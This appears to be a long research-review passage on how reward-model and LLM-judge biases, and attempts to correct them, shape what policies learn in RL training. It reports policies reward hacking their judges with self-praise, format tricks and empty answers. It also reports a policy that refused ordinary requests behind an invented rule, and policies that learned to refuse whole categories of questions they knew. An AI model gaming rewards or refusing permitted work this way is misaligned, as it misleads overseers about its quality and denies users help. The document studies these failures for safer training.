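The benchmark contains no information about the starting policy, so it can't distinguish the four rows. Removing the length bonus raises quality in the second row because that policy's longer answers tend to be worse, but lowers it in the fourth, where longer answers tend to be better.

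The second theorem shows that developers can always tell the outcomes of the two trained policies apart if they know the average true reward and the average of every unwanted feature for both. This is almost true by definition, since those averages define the outcomes. Developers can use the theorem to decide what to measure, but they rarely have the trustworthy measure of true reward or the complete list of unwanted features that it requires.

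Both theorems assume that a policy gives one response to one prompt, that training reaches the ideal policy in the formula above, that the rewards and features are bounded, and that no feature is a combination of the others. The impossibility result also requires the benchmark outputs to differ from what the starting policy writes, as they do on most public benchmarks.

Developers can estimate the outcome of training without running it if the benchmark consists of the starting policy's answers and they know the KL weight. They weight each answer by exp(reward / KL weight), first with the original reward and then with the corrected one, and compare the two averages. This estimate is poor when training moves the policy far from its starting point. With a KL weight of 0.02, an answer whose reward is 0.1 higher counts about 148 times as much, so a few answers would determine the estimate. Answers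 that the starting policy almost never writes would be missing from the benchmark.

The impossibility theorem also does not establish how often benchmarks mislead in practice. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen and others compared ten reward models' accuracy on a benchmark with how well the optimised policies scored under the other reward models. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. A benchmark can therefore help developers discard bad reward models, but it is weak evidence that a particular correction will work in training.

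### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution in a real training run. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on everyday chatbot prompts, with groups of four answers and a limit of 256 tokens per answer. A separate reward model with 8 billion parameters, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored the answers. The researchers subtracted a length penalty from each score:

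reward = score from the reward model − penalty × number of tokens / 100

They trained four policies with different random seeds at each penalty (0, 4 and 8). Each policy then answered 1,000 factual questions from TriviaQA and stated the probability that each answer was right. The AUC in the table measures how well these probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam benchmark.

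| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty 4 | Penalty 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

With the larger penalty, answers became shorter as intended, but the policy made more errors and became more confident. Neither problem appeared in training without a penalty, so the penalty must be responsible. The changes at a penalty of 4 are too small to distinguish from chance. A developer who checked only answer length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed both problems.

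The researchers classify this as harmful substitution, with confidence replacing length. Their explanation is plausible, since other studies have found that models hedge at greater length when they are unsure and that reward models prefer confident answers. But they did not test whether the reward for confidence drove the change. They also did not count refusals, which could have lowered accuracy.

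The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43. Of that 0.19 increase, 0.15 came from a drop in accuracy and the rest from a rise in confidence. The run is therefore stronger evidence that the penalty did harm than that confidence replaced length.

The penalty may also have been too strong. Without it, answers grew by only 12 tokens on average, perhaps partly because of the 256-token limit, so there was little added length to remove. A penalty of 8 made the answers 22 tokens shorter than before training. The researchers set the penalty by hand instead of estimating the reward model's length bonus, and a correction fitted to that bonus might have done less damage.

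After a correction, training can push policies toward different flaws in different runs. In an earlier experiment by Miao and others, which Lamparth and colleagues discuss, a similar length penalty appeared to leave policies refusing too cautiously, almost the opposite of overconfidence. Policies could also exploit many other flaws in the Skywork reward model used here. A separate audit tested 17 suspected biases and found ten features that the model rewarded but a stronger language model disliked, including triple spaces between words and made-up quotations from named officials. The audit didn't test whether a policy would learn them.

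### Two published corrections under best-of-N

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published corrections for length bias. The first, from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024), estimates the length bonus from the reward model's own scores. For each answer, it fits a line to the scores of the answers in the dataset closest to it in length, giving the nearest ones the most weight. It then subtracts the line's value at that length, which is the estimated bonus, from the answer's score. The method can fit a curved relationship between length and reward, as long as the bonus changes gradually.

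The method has to assume that answers of different lengths are equally good on average. It also pools answers to different prompts, which can create a new bias among answers to the same prompt. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 words, both scored 1, and another has answers of 300 and 400 words, both scored 3. The reward model has no preference for length within either prompt. But a straight line through all four points rises by 0.8 per 100 words, and subtracting it gives these scores:

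| | Words | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 100 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Prompt A | 200 | 1 | −0.6 |
| Prompt B | 300 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Prompt B | 400 | 3 | −0.2 |

The corrected score has no correlation with length across all four answers. But for each prompt, the shorter answer now scores 0.8 points higher, so both best-of-N and GRPO would favour short answers.

The second correction comes from *One Bias After Another* (2026), an earlier paper by Fein, Lamparth and others. The researchers average the reward model's internal activations separately for long and short answers to the same prompts, and treat the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents length. They then remove that direction from the activations before the model computes its score. Like best-of-N, this correction compares answers to the same prompt from the start.

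The re-test used five reward models. For each prompt, each reward model chose among 64 answers from a small Llama model. One set of prompts came from AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark, and the other from GSM8K. The researchers fitted each correction on some prompts and tested it on others.

Across all the AlpacaEval answers together, the calibration cut the average absolute correlation between reward and length for the five models from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, this correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The next table gives the results for each reward model. The length-adjusted win rate compares answers picked with the corrected reward to those picked with the original, so a figure above 50% means that the correction helped.

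| Reward model | Length correlation: original | Calibrated | Direction removed | Win rate: calibrated | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Llama RM-RB2 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
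| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Calibration improved the selected answers for two reward models, made them worse for two and had no clear effect on the fifth. For the three Skywork models, it turned a preference for long answers into a preference for short ones. Removing the length direction brought the correlation with length closer to zero for every model and improved the answers for four of the five.

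After calibration, all five reward models preferred longer answers on the maths questions. Their average accuracy was 62.1% with the original rewards, 61.2% after calibration and 62.8% after removing the length direction. Most changes were small, but calibration lowered accuracy by 3.6 points with Llama RM-RB2, and removing the length direction raised it by 3.6 points with the old DeBERTa model.

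A low correlation between reward and length among answers to the same prompt also didn't reliably predict a good win rate. Removing the length direction from the Llama RM-RB2 model left almost no such correlation, yet that combination had the worst win rate in the table. The calibrated Skywork Qwen 0.6B had the strongest length bias after correction, but its win rate was above 50%. A better bias measure alone would therefore not have shown which corrections helped.

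The researchers did not measure how other unwanted features changed in these re-tests, so the corrections with worse results could be cases of bias substitution or overcorrection. They also used one calibration strength throughout, although the original method lets developers adjust it. They were comparing a rival method with one that several of them had helped develop, so an independent repeat would be useful.

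### What thirty published methods report

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on reducing biases in reward models and in related training methods. Five methods lowered the true reward in at least one setting, including the two in the re-tests. Another 12 papers reported an improvement in the trained or selected outputs but didn't report how the other unwanted features changed. The remaining 13 didn't measure the effect on true reward after optimisation.

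None of the 30 therefore reported enough to establish success without side effects, but that doesn't mean the methods failed. The 12 with better outputs may be useful even if they have side effects. For example, a developer might accept slightly more formatting to get more accurate answers. But no paper in the survey measured the resulting policy's confidence, even though shorter answers leave less room for hedging.

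### From reward models to prompted judges and agents

All these experiments used trained reward models on single-turn tasks. Extending the results to a prompted judge assumes that the judge's average score for a given answer stays fixed during training. A pointwise judge with a fixed prompt meets this assumption well enough, since repeated calls only add noise. A pairwise judge meets it less well, because an answer's reward depends on its opponent. If the opponents are other rollouts from the same policy, the reward for the same answer changes as the policy improves.

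A warning in the prompt or a round of retraining also does more than subtract one feature, and may change several of the judge's preferences at once. The combined prompt in Soumik's tests, for example, moved most judges towards longer answers. The broad argument still applies, because developers measure the effect on one set of outputs and train on another. But they can't use the covariance calculation to predict side effects unless they know how all the weights changed.

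Swapping the order of candidates is less prone to this problem than correcting for length. If the order is truly random, an answer's position is uncorrelated with its length, confidence or any other feature, so removing the position bonus doesn't uncover another bias that it had been masking.

One can treat an agent's whole trajectory as a single long response. The impossibility result then applies to agents too, since a single-turn task is a trajectory with one step. The formula for the ideal policy doesn't apply exactly, because an agent chooses its actions but not the tool outputs or web pages that follow. The rewards may also arrive at each step instead of at the end.

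A correction could go wrong more easily with agents, because an agent's early actions change the situations it sees later. For example, a length penalty meant to discourage needless tool calls could also discourage useful checks. Whether it does depends on how often the policy's extra steps are useful checks, which the experiments on chatbot answers don't measure.

### A training test for a correction

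Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction under optimisation before claiming that it works. For an agent judge, their advice could become the following test:

1. Choose at least two starting policies from different model families.
2. Train each briefly with the original judge and with the corrected judge, keeping the tasks, training settings and number of steps the same.
3. Measure true success on new tasks with evidence that doesn't come from either judge, such as the final state of a database or blinded human labels.
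4. Measure the targeted bias and a list of other features, including length, stated confidence and agreement with the user. For agents, it makes sense to add the number of tool calls, skipped checks, refusals and unsupported claims of success.
5. If success falls, repeat the run with weaker versions of the correction.

The last step shows whether the correction was merely too strong. If half the correction works better than none, developers can use the weaker version. If every strength makes the policy worse, the feature probably carried useful information, and they need a correction that separates the useful part from the bias.

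Running several random seeds matters more than using a very large test set. In the length-penalty experiment, TriviaQA accuracy at the largest penalty had a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.52. With 1,000 questions, sampling the questions would by itself give an interval of only about ±3 points, so most of the uncertainty came from differences between training runs. Testing two judges on two starting policies with four seeds each takes 16 short runs. Best-of-N is a first test that needs less compute, but it can only select outputs that the starting policy already produces.

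Measuring many features also creates false alarms. If developers check five unrelated features and flag any change that would occur by chance at most 5% of the time, they have a 23% chance of flagging at least one even when none has really changed. They can repeat the runs for a flagged feature before rejecting the correction.

A successful test covers only the features developers listed and the length of training they tried. The collapse in Rentschler and Roberts' experiments came late, so a brief run could have made the reward look safe. Developers can repeat the measurements at intervals during the full run and add any new trick they find to the list.

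## What policies learned from their judges in controlled training runs

Researchers have trained the same policies with different judges in experiments on single-turn tasks. They changed one thing about the judge at a time, such as adding a bias, switching its reasoning before scoring on or off, or altering a few of its verdicts.

### Adding one bias to a judge

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran a debiasing experiment in reverse by adding one known bias to an ordinary judge. Training with the original judge shows what would have happened without that bias.

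The controlled runs used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on either general instructions or health questions. One judge scored each answer against a rubric. A second judge, built on the same model, checked whether the answer had a particular feature: certain words, a phrase of blessing, praise of the answer itself, or a set format.

reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has the feature, otherwise 0)

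The bonus is large, since the researchers counted any rubric score above 0.5 as a success. In six of the eight combinations of feature and dataset, the policy learned to produce the feature. The total reward kept rising while the rubric score fell or levelled off. In the other two, the feature may have been too rare in the policy's answers for the policy to find it in time.

The table gives scores on a benchmark for each kind of task. The dashes mark the two combinations without reward hacking.

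| Judge used in training | Instruction following | Health |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| No added bias | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for a format | 27.3 | – |
| Bonus for blessings | – | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

Every added bias lowered performance, and self-praise lowered it the most on both tasks. But on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark graded by a language model, the instruction-following policy that had learned self-praise scored 10.5, while the one trained without an added bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's grader also rewards some of the same tricks.

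The policy exploited some biases much sooner than others. On the instruction-following task, it began exploiting the bonus for certain words at step 116, the format bonus at step 301 and the self-praise bonus at step 478. Early in training, the rewarded words were slightly more common in good answers than in bad ones, while self-praise was much more common in bad ones. Health questions showed the same pattern. When a feature tends to accompany good answers, ordinary learning makes it more common, which gives the policy more chances to collect the bonus. This fits the role of correlated features in Lamparth and colleagues' analysis, although there are only six cases.

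### Judges trained to imitate a stronger judge

Developers could also try to remove a judge's biases by training it to agree with a better judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this on single answers. They treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold-standard judge and had it score answers from 0 to 9. They then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 of those scores.

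Some of these judges gave a score without any reasoning. Others reasoned first. The reasoning judges learned to reproduce the gold-standard judge's written reasoning along with its scores, a process called distillation, and then trained further with GRPO. Their reward in that second stage was 1 for an exact match with the gold-standard score and fell with the square of the error:

reward = 1 − (predicted score − gold-standard score)² / 81

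The researchers then used the judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. For each reward, they averaged the judge's possible scores, weighted by probability, instead of taking the most likely score. For example, if the judge assigned a probability of 0.6 to a score of 7 and 0.4 to a score of 8, the reward was 7.4. This averaging leaves fewer ties within a GRPO group.

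A judge's agreement with the gold-standard judge on a fixed set of answers poorly predicted what policies learned from it in training. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement.

| Judge used in training | Agreement | Gold-standard judge's final view of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric | 89.7 | Low |
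| 8B, reasoning, trained with GRPO alone | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled then GRPO | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled then GRPO | 89.3 | High |

The gold-standard judge wrote the rubrics in the second row, one for each prompt. The rubrics raised agreement from 41.7 to 60.9 for the 14B model before fine-tuning, but by only about two points after fine-tuning. The policies still hacked the reward, earning close to the maximum from the judge that trained them while the gold-standard judge scored them lower and lower. Larger judges without reasoning delayed this decline but didn't prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't prevent it either.

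The judges in the third and fourth rows have almost the same agreement, but their policies had opposite results. A developer choosing between them by benchmark would have had no reason to prefer the one that produced the high-scoring policies. Longer reasoning also helped. Judges distilled from shorter reasoning, averaging 43 or 200 tokens instead of 982, generally produced policies that the gold-standard judge rated lower.

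However, the Llama 3.1 8B policy trained with the 4B distilled judge earned high scores without giving good answers. In over 100 outputs that Liu and colleagues inspected, the policy consistently refused ordinary requests, made up a rule to justify the refusal, and praised its own response. The gold-standard judge rewarded this as highly as the smaller judge did.

Both kinds of judge led to reward hacking. A likely explanation is that policies trained with the weaker copies learned to exploit errors that the gold-standard judge did not share. The distilled judges copied the gold-standard judge more faithfully, so the policy found a weakness common to both, which the gold-standard scores could not reveal.

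Warnings in the prompt did not help either. The judges' prompt included rules against manipulative answers from the start because the researchers had seen such answers in preliminary runs. After finding the new exploit, they rewrote the gold-standard judge's prompt several times to target it, but the judge still failed to detect it. They do not report training a new policy with the revised prompt.

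Gold-standard scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, and most of the gain came in the rapid rise that followed. This suggests that the policies discovered an effective trick at about that point. A trial that stopped after 600 steps could have missed the rapid rise.

The exploit also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge not used in training. On the creative-writing part of a newer version of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. This ranked the policy, an 8-billion-parameter model that refused to do the task, above Gemini 2.5. The two Qwen policies scored lower, so the result may depend on the starting model.

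Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairwise judges, which compared the answers within each group. The reasoning judge agreed with the gold standard on 94.8% of pairs and the non-reasoning judge on 90.0%. As before, the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge hacked the reward in a way that the gold-standard judge penalised, while the policy trained with the reasoning judge scored highly by manipulating both its own judge and the gold-standard judge. The latter policy scored 86.2% on Arena-Hard's more difficult prompts, almost level with OpenAI's o3 and up from 39.1% for the earlier Llama policy. Training took roughly six times as long as with a pointwise judge, so the researchers ran only a small version of the test.

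### When a few verdicts become a rule

A policy can also learn something harmful from a judge without manipulating it. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained policies with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0, and an abstention 0.5. Answering therefore had a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the judge was more likely than not to accept the answer.

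At its default setting, the main judge accepted 70–80% of the untrained policies' answers, including many wrong ones, and the policies learned to answer everything. The researchers made the judges stricter by raising the probability of correctness required to accept an answer. At the strictest setting, judges accepted about 35% of the answers.

Across 814 runs, reward errors about single answers barely spread to new questions. In one test, the reward accepted a fixed 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a formula with no pattern that the policy could detect. The policies memorised which wrong answers the reward accepted for each training question. After training, it accepted 83–85% of their wrong answers to those questions, but only 35–36% of their wrong answers to new questions, as expected by chance.

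Correct verdicts also generalized little to new questions. Training with the answer key, or with the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge, corrected only about one more answer per hundred new questions than training without any outside knowledge. The trained policies chose which questions to answer about as well as the untrained model could by sampling 32 answers and abstaining when those answers disagreed.

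The judge's errors on a recognisable kind of question spread widely to other questions of that kind. The 750 training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Republic. Llama 3.1 8B answered 12 of them correctly, but the strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. The judge had given "Rome" a 96% chance of being correct, below the 98% that the strict setting required. After training, the policy refused to answer for 98% of the 187 other former states whose capitals it had known. It still answered almost all questions about present-day countries.

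Under GRPO, a judge's verdict on a correct answer can strongly reward or penalize abstaining. If seven of eight rollouts give the right capital and one abstains, the abstention gets an advantage of −2.65 if the judge accepts the capital and +2.65 if the judge rejects it. When the researchers prevented the policy from saying "I don't know", it could still correctly name 94% of the capitals it had refused to give.

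### Changing only twelve verdicts

Yue and Vance tested whether these few verdicts caused the refusals by copying one strict judge's rejections and then setting the verdicts on the 12 former-state answers by hand. They changed nothing else in the reward. The table shows how many of the known former-state capitals each policy refused to give on new questions.

| Rejected, out of 12 | Llama refused | Qwen refused |
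|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Each figure averages two runs, which sometimes differed widely. For example, with none of the 12 rejected, Llama refused 9% of the capitals in one run and 54% in the other. But each model refused more in every run with all 12 rejected than in any run with none rejected.

The effect was even clearer with a more lenient reward that accepted as many answers as the answer key. Llama abstained on 5% of the questions about former-state capitals when the reward accepted all 12 training answers, and on 90% when the reward rejected them all. Both times it abstained on only 6–8% of new questions overall, so a developer watching that rate would have seen nothing wrong.

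Four real judges were set to accept the same share of answers as the answer key. Two of them caused Llama to refuse 42% and 38% of the capitals, with individual runs ranging from 10% to 68%. The other two caused it to refuse 7% and 3%. Rejecting correct answers at random, but equally often, led it to refuse only 4–5%.

A majority vote of five judges also failed. The panel separated right answers from wrong ones better than its individual members did. But when set to accept 35% of answers, it rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers, and the policies refused 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the capitals. The judges came from different developers but tended to reject the same correct answers. A looser panel rejected only two to four of the 12, but Yue and Vance did not train a policy with it.

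The policies also apparently learned a rule for each kind of question and applied it whether or not the judge would have accepted the particular answer. Llama refused to give 62–95% of the former-state capitals that a strict judge would have accepted. One judge rejected 46% of Llama's correct answers about present-day capitals, but the policy trained with that judge refused only 5% of them.

The effects of errors tied to features of the answer itself also carried over to new questions. A reward that accepted long wrong answers led to longer answers on new questions in all eight runs. The effect was about two thirds as large on new questions as on the training questions, whereas the effect of patternless errors carried over almost not at all. This suggests that developers should first correct errors tied to a feature the policy can recognise, such as length or the type of task.

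### Using the policy's own answers as the reward

Since the policies gained so little from the judges' knowledge, Yue and Vance tried training without a judge. They sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 samples gave the same answer, that answer earned the reward. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned it.

Across six combinations of model and dataset, this reward scored 0.2 points below the answer key on a 100-point scale, with an uncertainty range from 1.1 below to 0.7 above. Policies trained with it refused 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama) of the questions about capitals of former states whose answers they knew, compared with 82% and 98% for policies trained with the main judge at its strictest setting. It also needed only 24,000 short samples, collected once, instead of up to 30,720 judge calls in every run.

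How well the method works depends on how overconfident the starting model is. On one dataset, Qwen's answers were right only half the time even when 29 of the 32 samples agreed. With the threshold at 20, the policy was rewarded for many wrong answers and finished 3.4 points below the one trained with the answer key. Raising the threshold to 27 fixed this, but finding the right threshold requires some labelled questions.

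Better judges still outperformed the policy's own vote. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 2.0 points higher on average, and a smaller judge that could see the reference answers scored 3.1 points higher. Voting also suits short answers that can match exactly. Two agents can complete the same task through different actions, so it is less clear what should match across their trajectories.

All these policies answered short questions from memory and were trained with a penalty that kept them close to the starting model. In one attempt on a different refusal task, the judges' rejections didn't concentrate on particular categories, so the researchers could not tell whether the effect would appear there.

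### Predicting the first exploit

Training failures would be easier to prevent if developers could tell in advance which of a judge's weaknesses a policy will find. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose a simple measure called exposure:

exposure = responses per training step × share that use the trick × share of those that the judge accepts

With 256 responses per step, a trick that appears in 4% of responses and fools the judge 40% of the time has an exposure of 4.1. A trick that appears in 1% of responses and fools the judge 90% of the time has an exposure of 2.3. An audit of the judge alone would rank the second trick as more dangerous, but the policy collects more rewards from the first.

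Lyu and colleagues tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems. They used 14 known kinds of empty answer, including stray symbols and unsupported claims that the answer is correct. The starting model gave such answers only 19 times in about 175,000 responses, so the researchers first fine-tuned it to produce each kind at one of three rates. They then trained it with GRPO for 300 steps against one of seven judges.

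The policy exploited a judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it first exploited the trick with the highest exposure. The trick that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. The judge's general accuracy predicted exploitation even less well. On hard problems, the policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but it exploited the model that judge was built from, which was 93.3% accurate, in only one.

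In six further runs, the researchers planted only two tricks, chosen so that exposure and one of its two components predicted different first exploits. Exposure predicted the first exploit correctly in all six. It also predicted reasonably well when exploitation would begin, since doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps before it started. In the main runs, policies learned no trick with an exposure below 1.92.

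Exposure predicts less about what happens later. In three of those six runs, the second trick eventually replaced the first because the judge accepted it more often. In two earlier runs, the researchers made the reward reject the winning trick, but the policy exploited another one, starting only 10 and 20 steps later than before.

The policy exploited judges only on hard problems. A trick that works half the time earns more reward on average than honest attempts that succeed 20% of the time, but less than honest attempts that succeed 65% of the time. GRPO also gives larger advantages to rare successes. Early in training, the judges accepted about 20% of responses to hard problems, so an accepted response had an advantage of roughly 1.9. They accepted about 64% on easy problems, where the advantage was roughly 0.7.

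These results come from one small model with artificially planted tricks. Three runs without planted tricks showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The method also requires developers to list the tricks in advance. Liu and colleagues' policies apparently took hundreds of steps to discover their exploit, so sampling the starting model might not have revealed it.

### What benchmark scores do predict

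Benchmarks are still useful for ruling out poor judges. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark in which a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four for most prompts. They then used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers to each question from seven other benchmarks, covering mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. The reward models' scores on *RewardBench 2* correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose.

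Malik and colleagues also trained policies with 17 of the reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement-learning algorithm. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. A comparison model trained directly on the same kind of preference data, without a separate reward model, averaged 60.3. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor training results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies of about the same quality, close to the comparison model's.

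Results were much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when their training prompts differed. In these cases, some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores failed to improve the policy at all. Developers who choose the top model from a leaderboard may therefore do worse than those who train a reward model from the model their policy starts from.

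Malik and colleagues reported the best version of each policy saved during training. This is a sensible way to compare what reward models can achieve, but it hides any later decline. Rentschler and Roberts' policies, for example, would have looked excellent if judged only by the versions saved before the collapse.

A benchmark may become less informative as it ages. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results in training. Perhaps developers had begun to optimise for the benchmark, or the remaining differences between good models had little to do with training. Malik and colleagues used mostly unpublished prompts in their newer test to make optimising for it harder.

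### The missing comparison for multi-step agents

No study named so far trains the same multi-step agent twice, once with a biased judge and once with a corrected one, so none directly measures how much debiasing helps agents that browse the web, operate desktop software, write code or play games. The closest experiments used two-step tasks (Farquhar and colleagues) and short conversations with shoppers (Liang and colleagues).

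The computing time required is probably one reason. Liu and colleagues' longest runs took about 120 hours on 64 graphics processors, half of them running the judge, and those policies only wrote single answers. An agent also has to wait for each page or program to respond. Hu and colleagues describe this delay as a bottleneck that is pushing developers to train agents in learned simulations of software instead. Small experiments are feasible, though, since each of Yue and Vance's runs took about three hours on one processor.

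Agents also rarely learn from a judge alone. Hu and colleagues describe a trend towards combining rule-based checks with judges and learned reward models, because rules are more reliable but don't cover every task. The other rewards limit how far an agent can exploit the judge, so results from policies trained on a judge's score alone may overstate the danger of exploitation.

Longer trajectories could also make exploitation worse, because each step gives the agent another chance to use a trick. A trick that an agent has a 0.1% chance of using at any one step would appear in about 5% of 50-step trajectories. If it fooled the judge 30% of the time, its exposure at 256 trajectories per update would be 3.7, compared with 0.08 for 256 single answers. Lyu and colleagues' small policy began to exploit its judges at a lower exposure than 3.7. However, a trick in one step out of 50 may sway a judge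 less than one that makes up the whole response.

Whether an agent would learn to give up on a whole kind of task depends on the reward for giving up. A support agent might get 0.5 for passing a case to a person and 1 for resolving it. If the judge accepts only 35% of correctly resolved refunds, a rate within the range found for judges in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, the agent gets more reward by passing every refund on. If passing a case on gets no reward, the agent has no such incentive. But when the judge rejects every rollout in a group, the agent learns nothing about refunds from that group.
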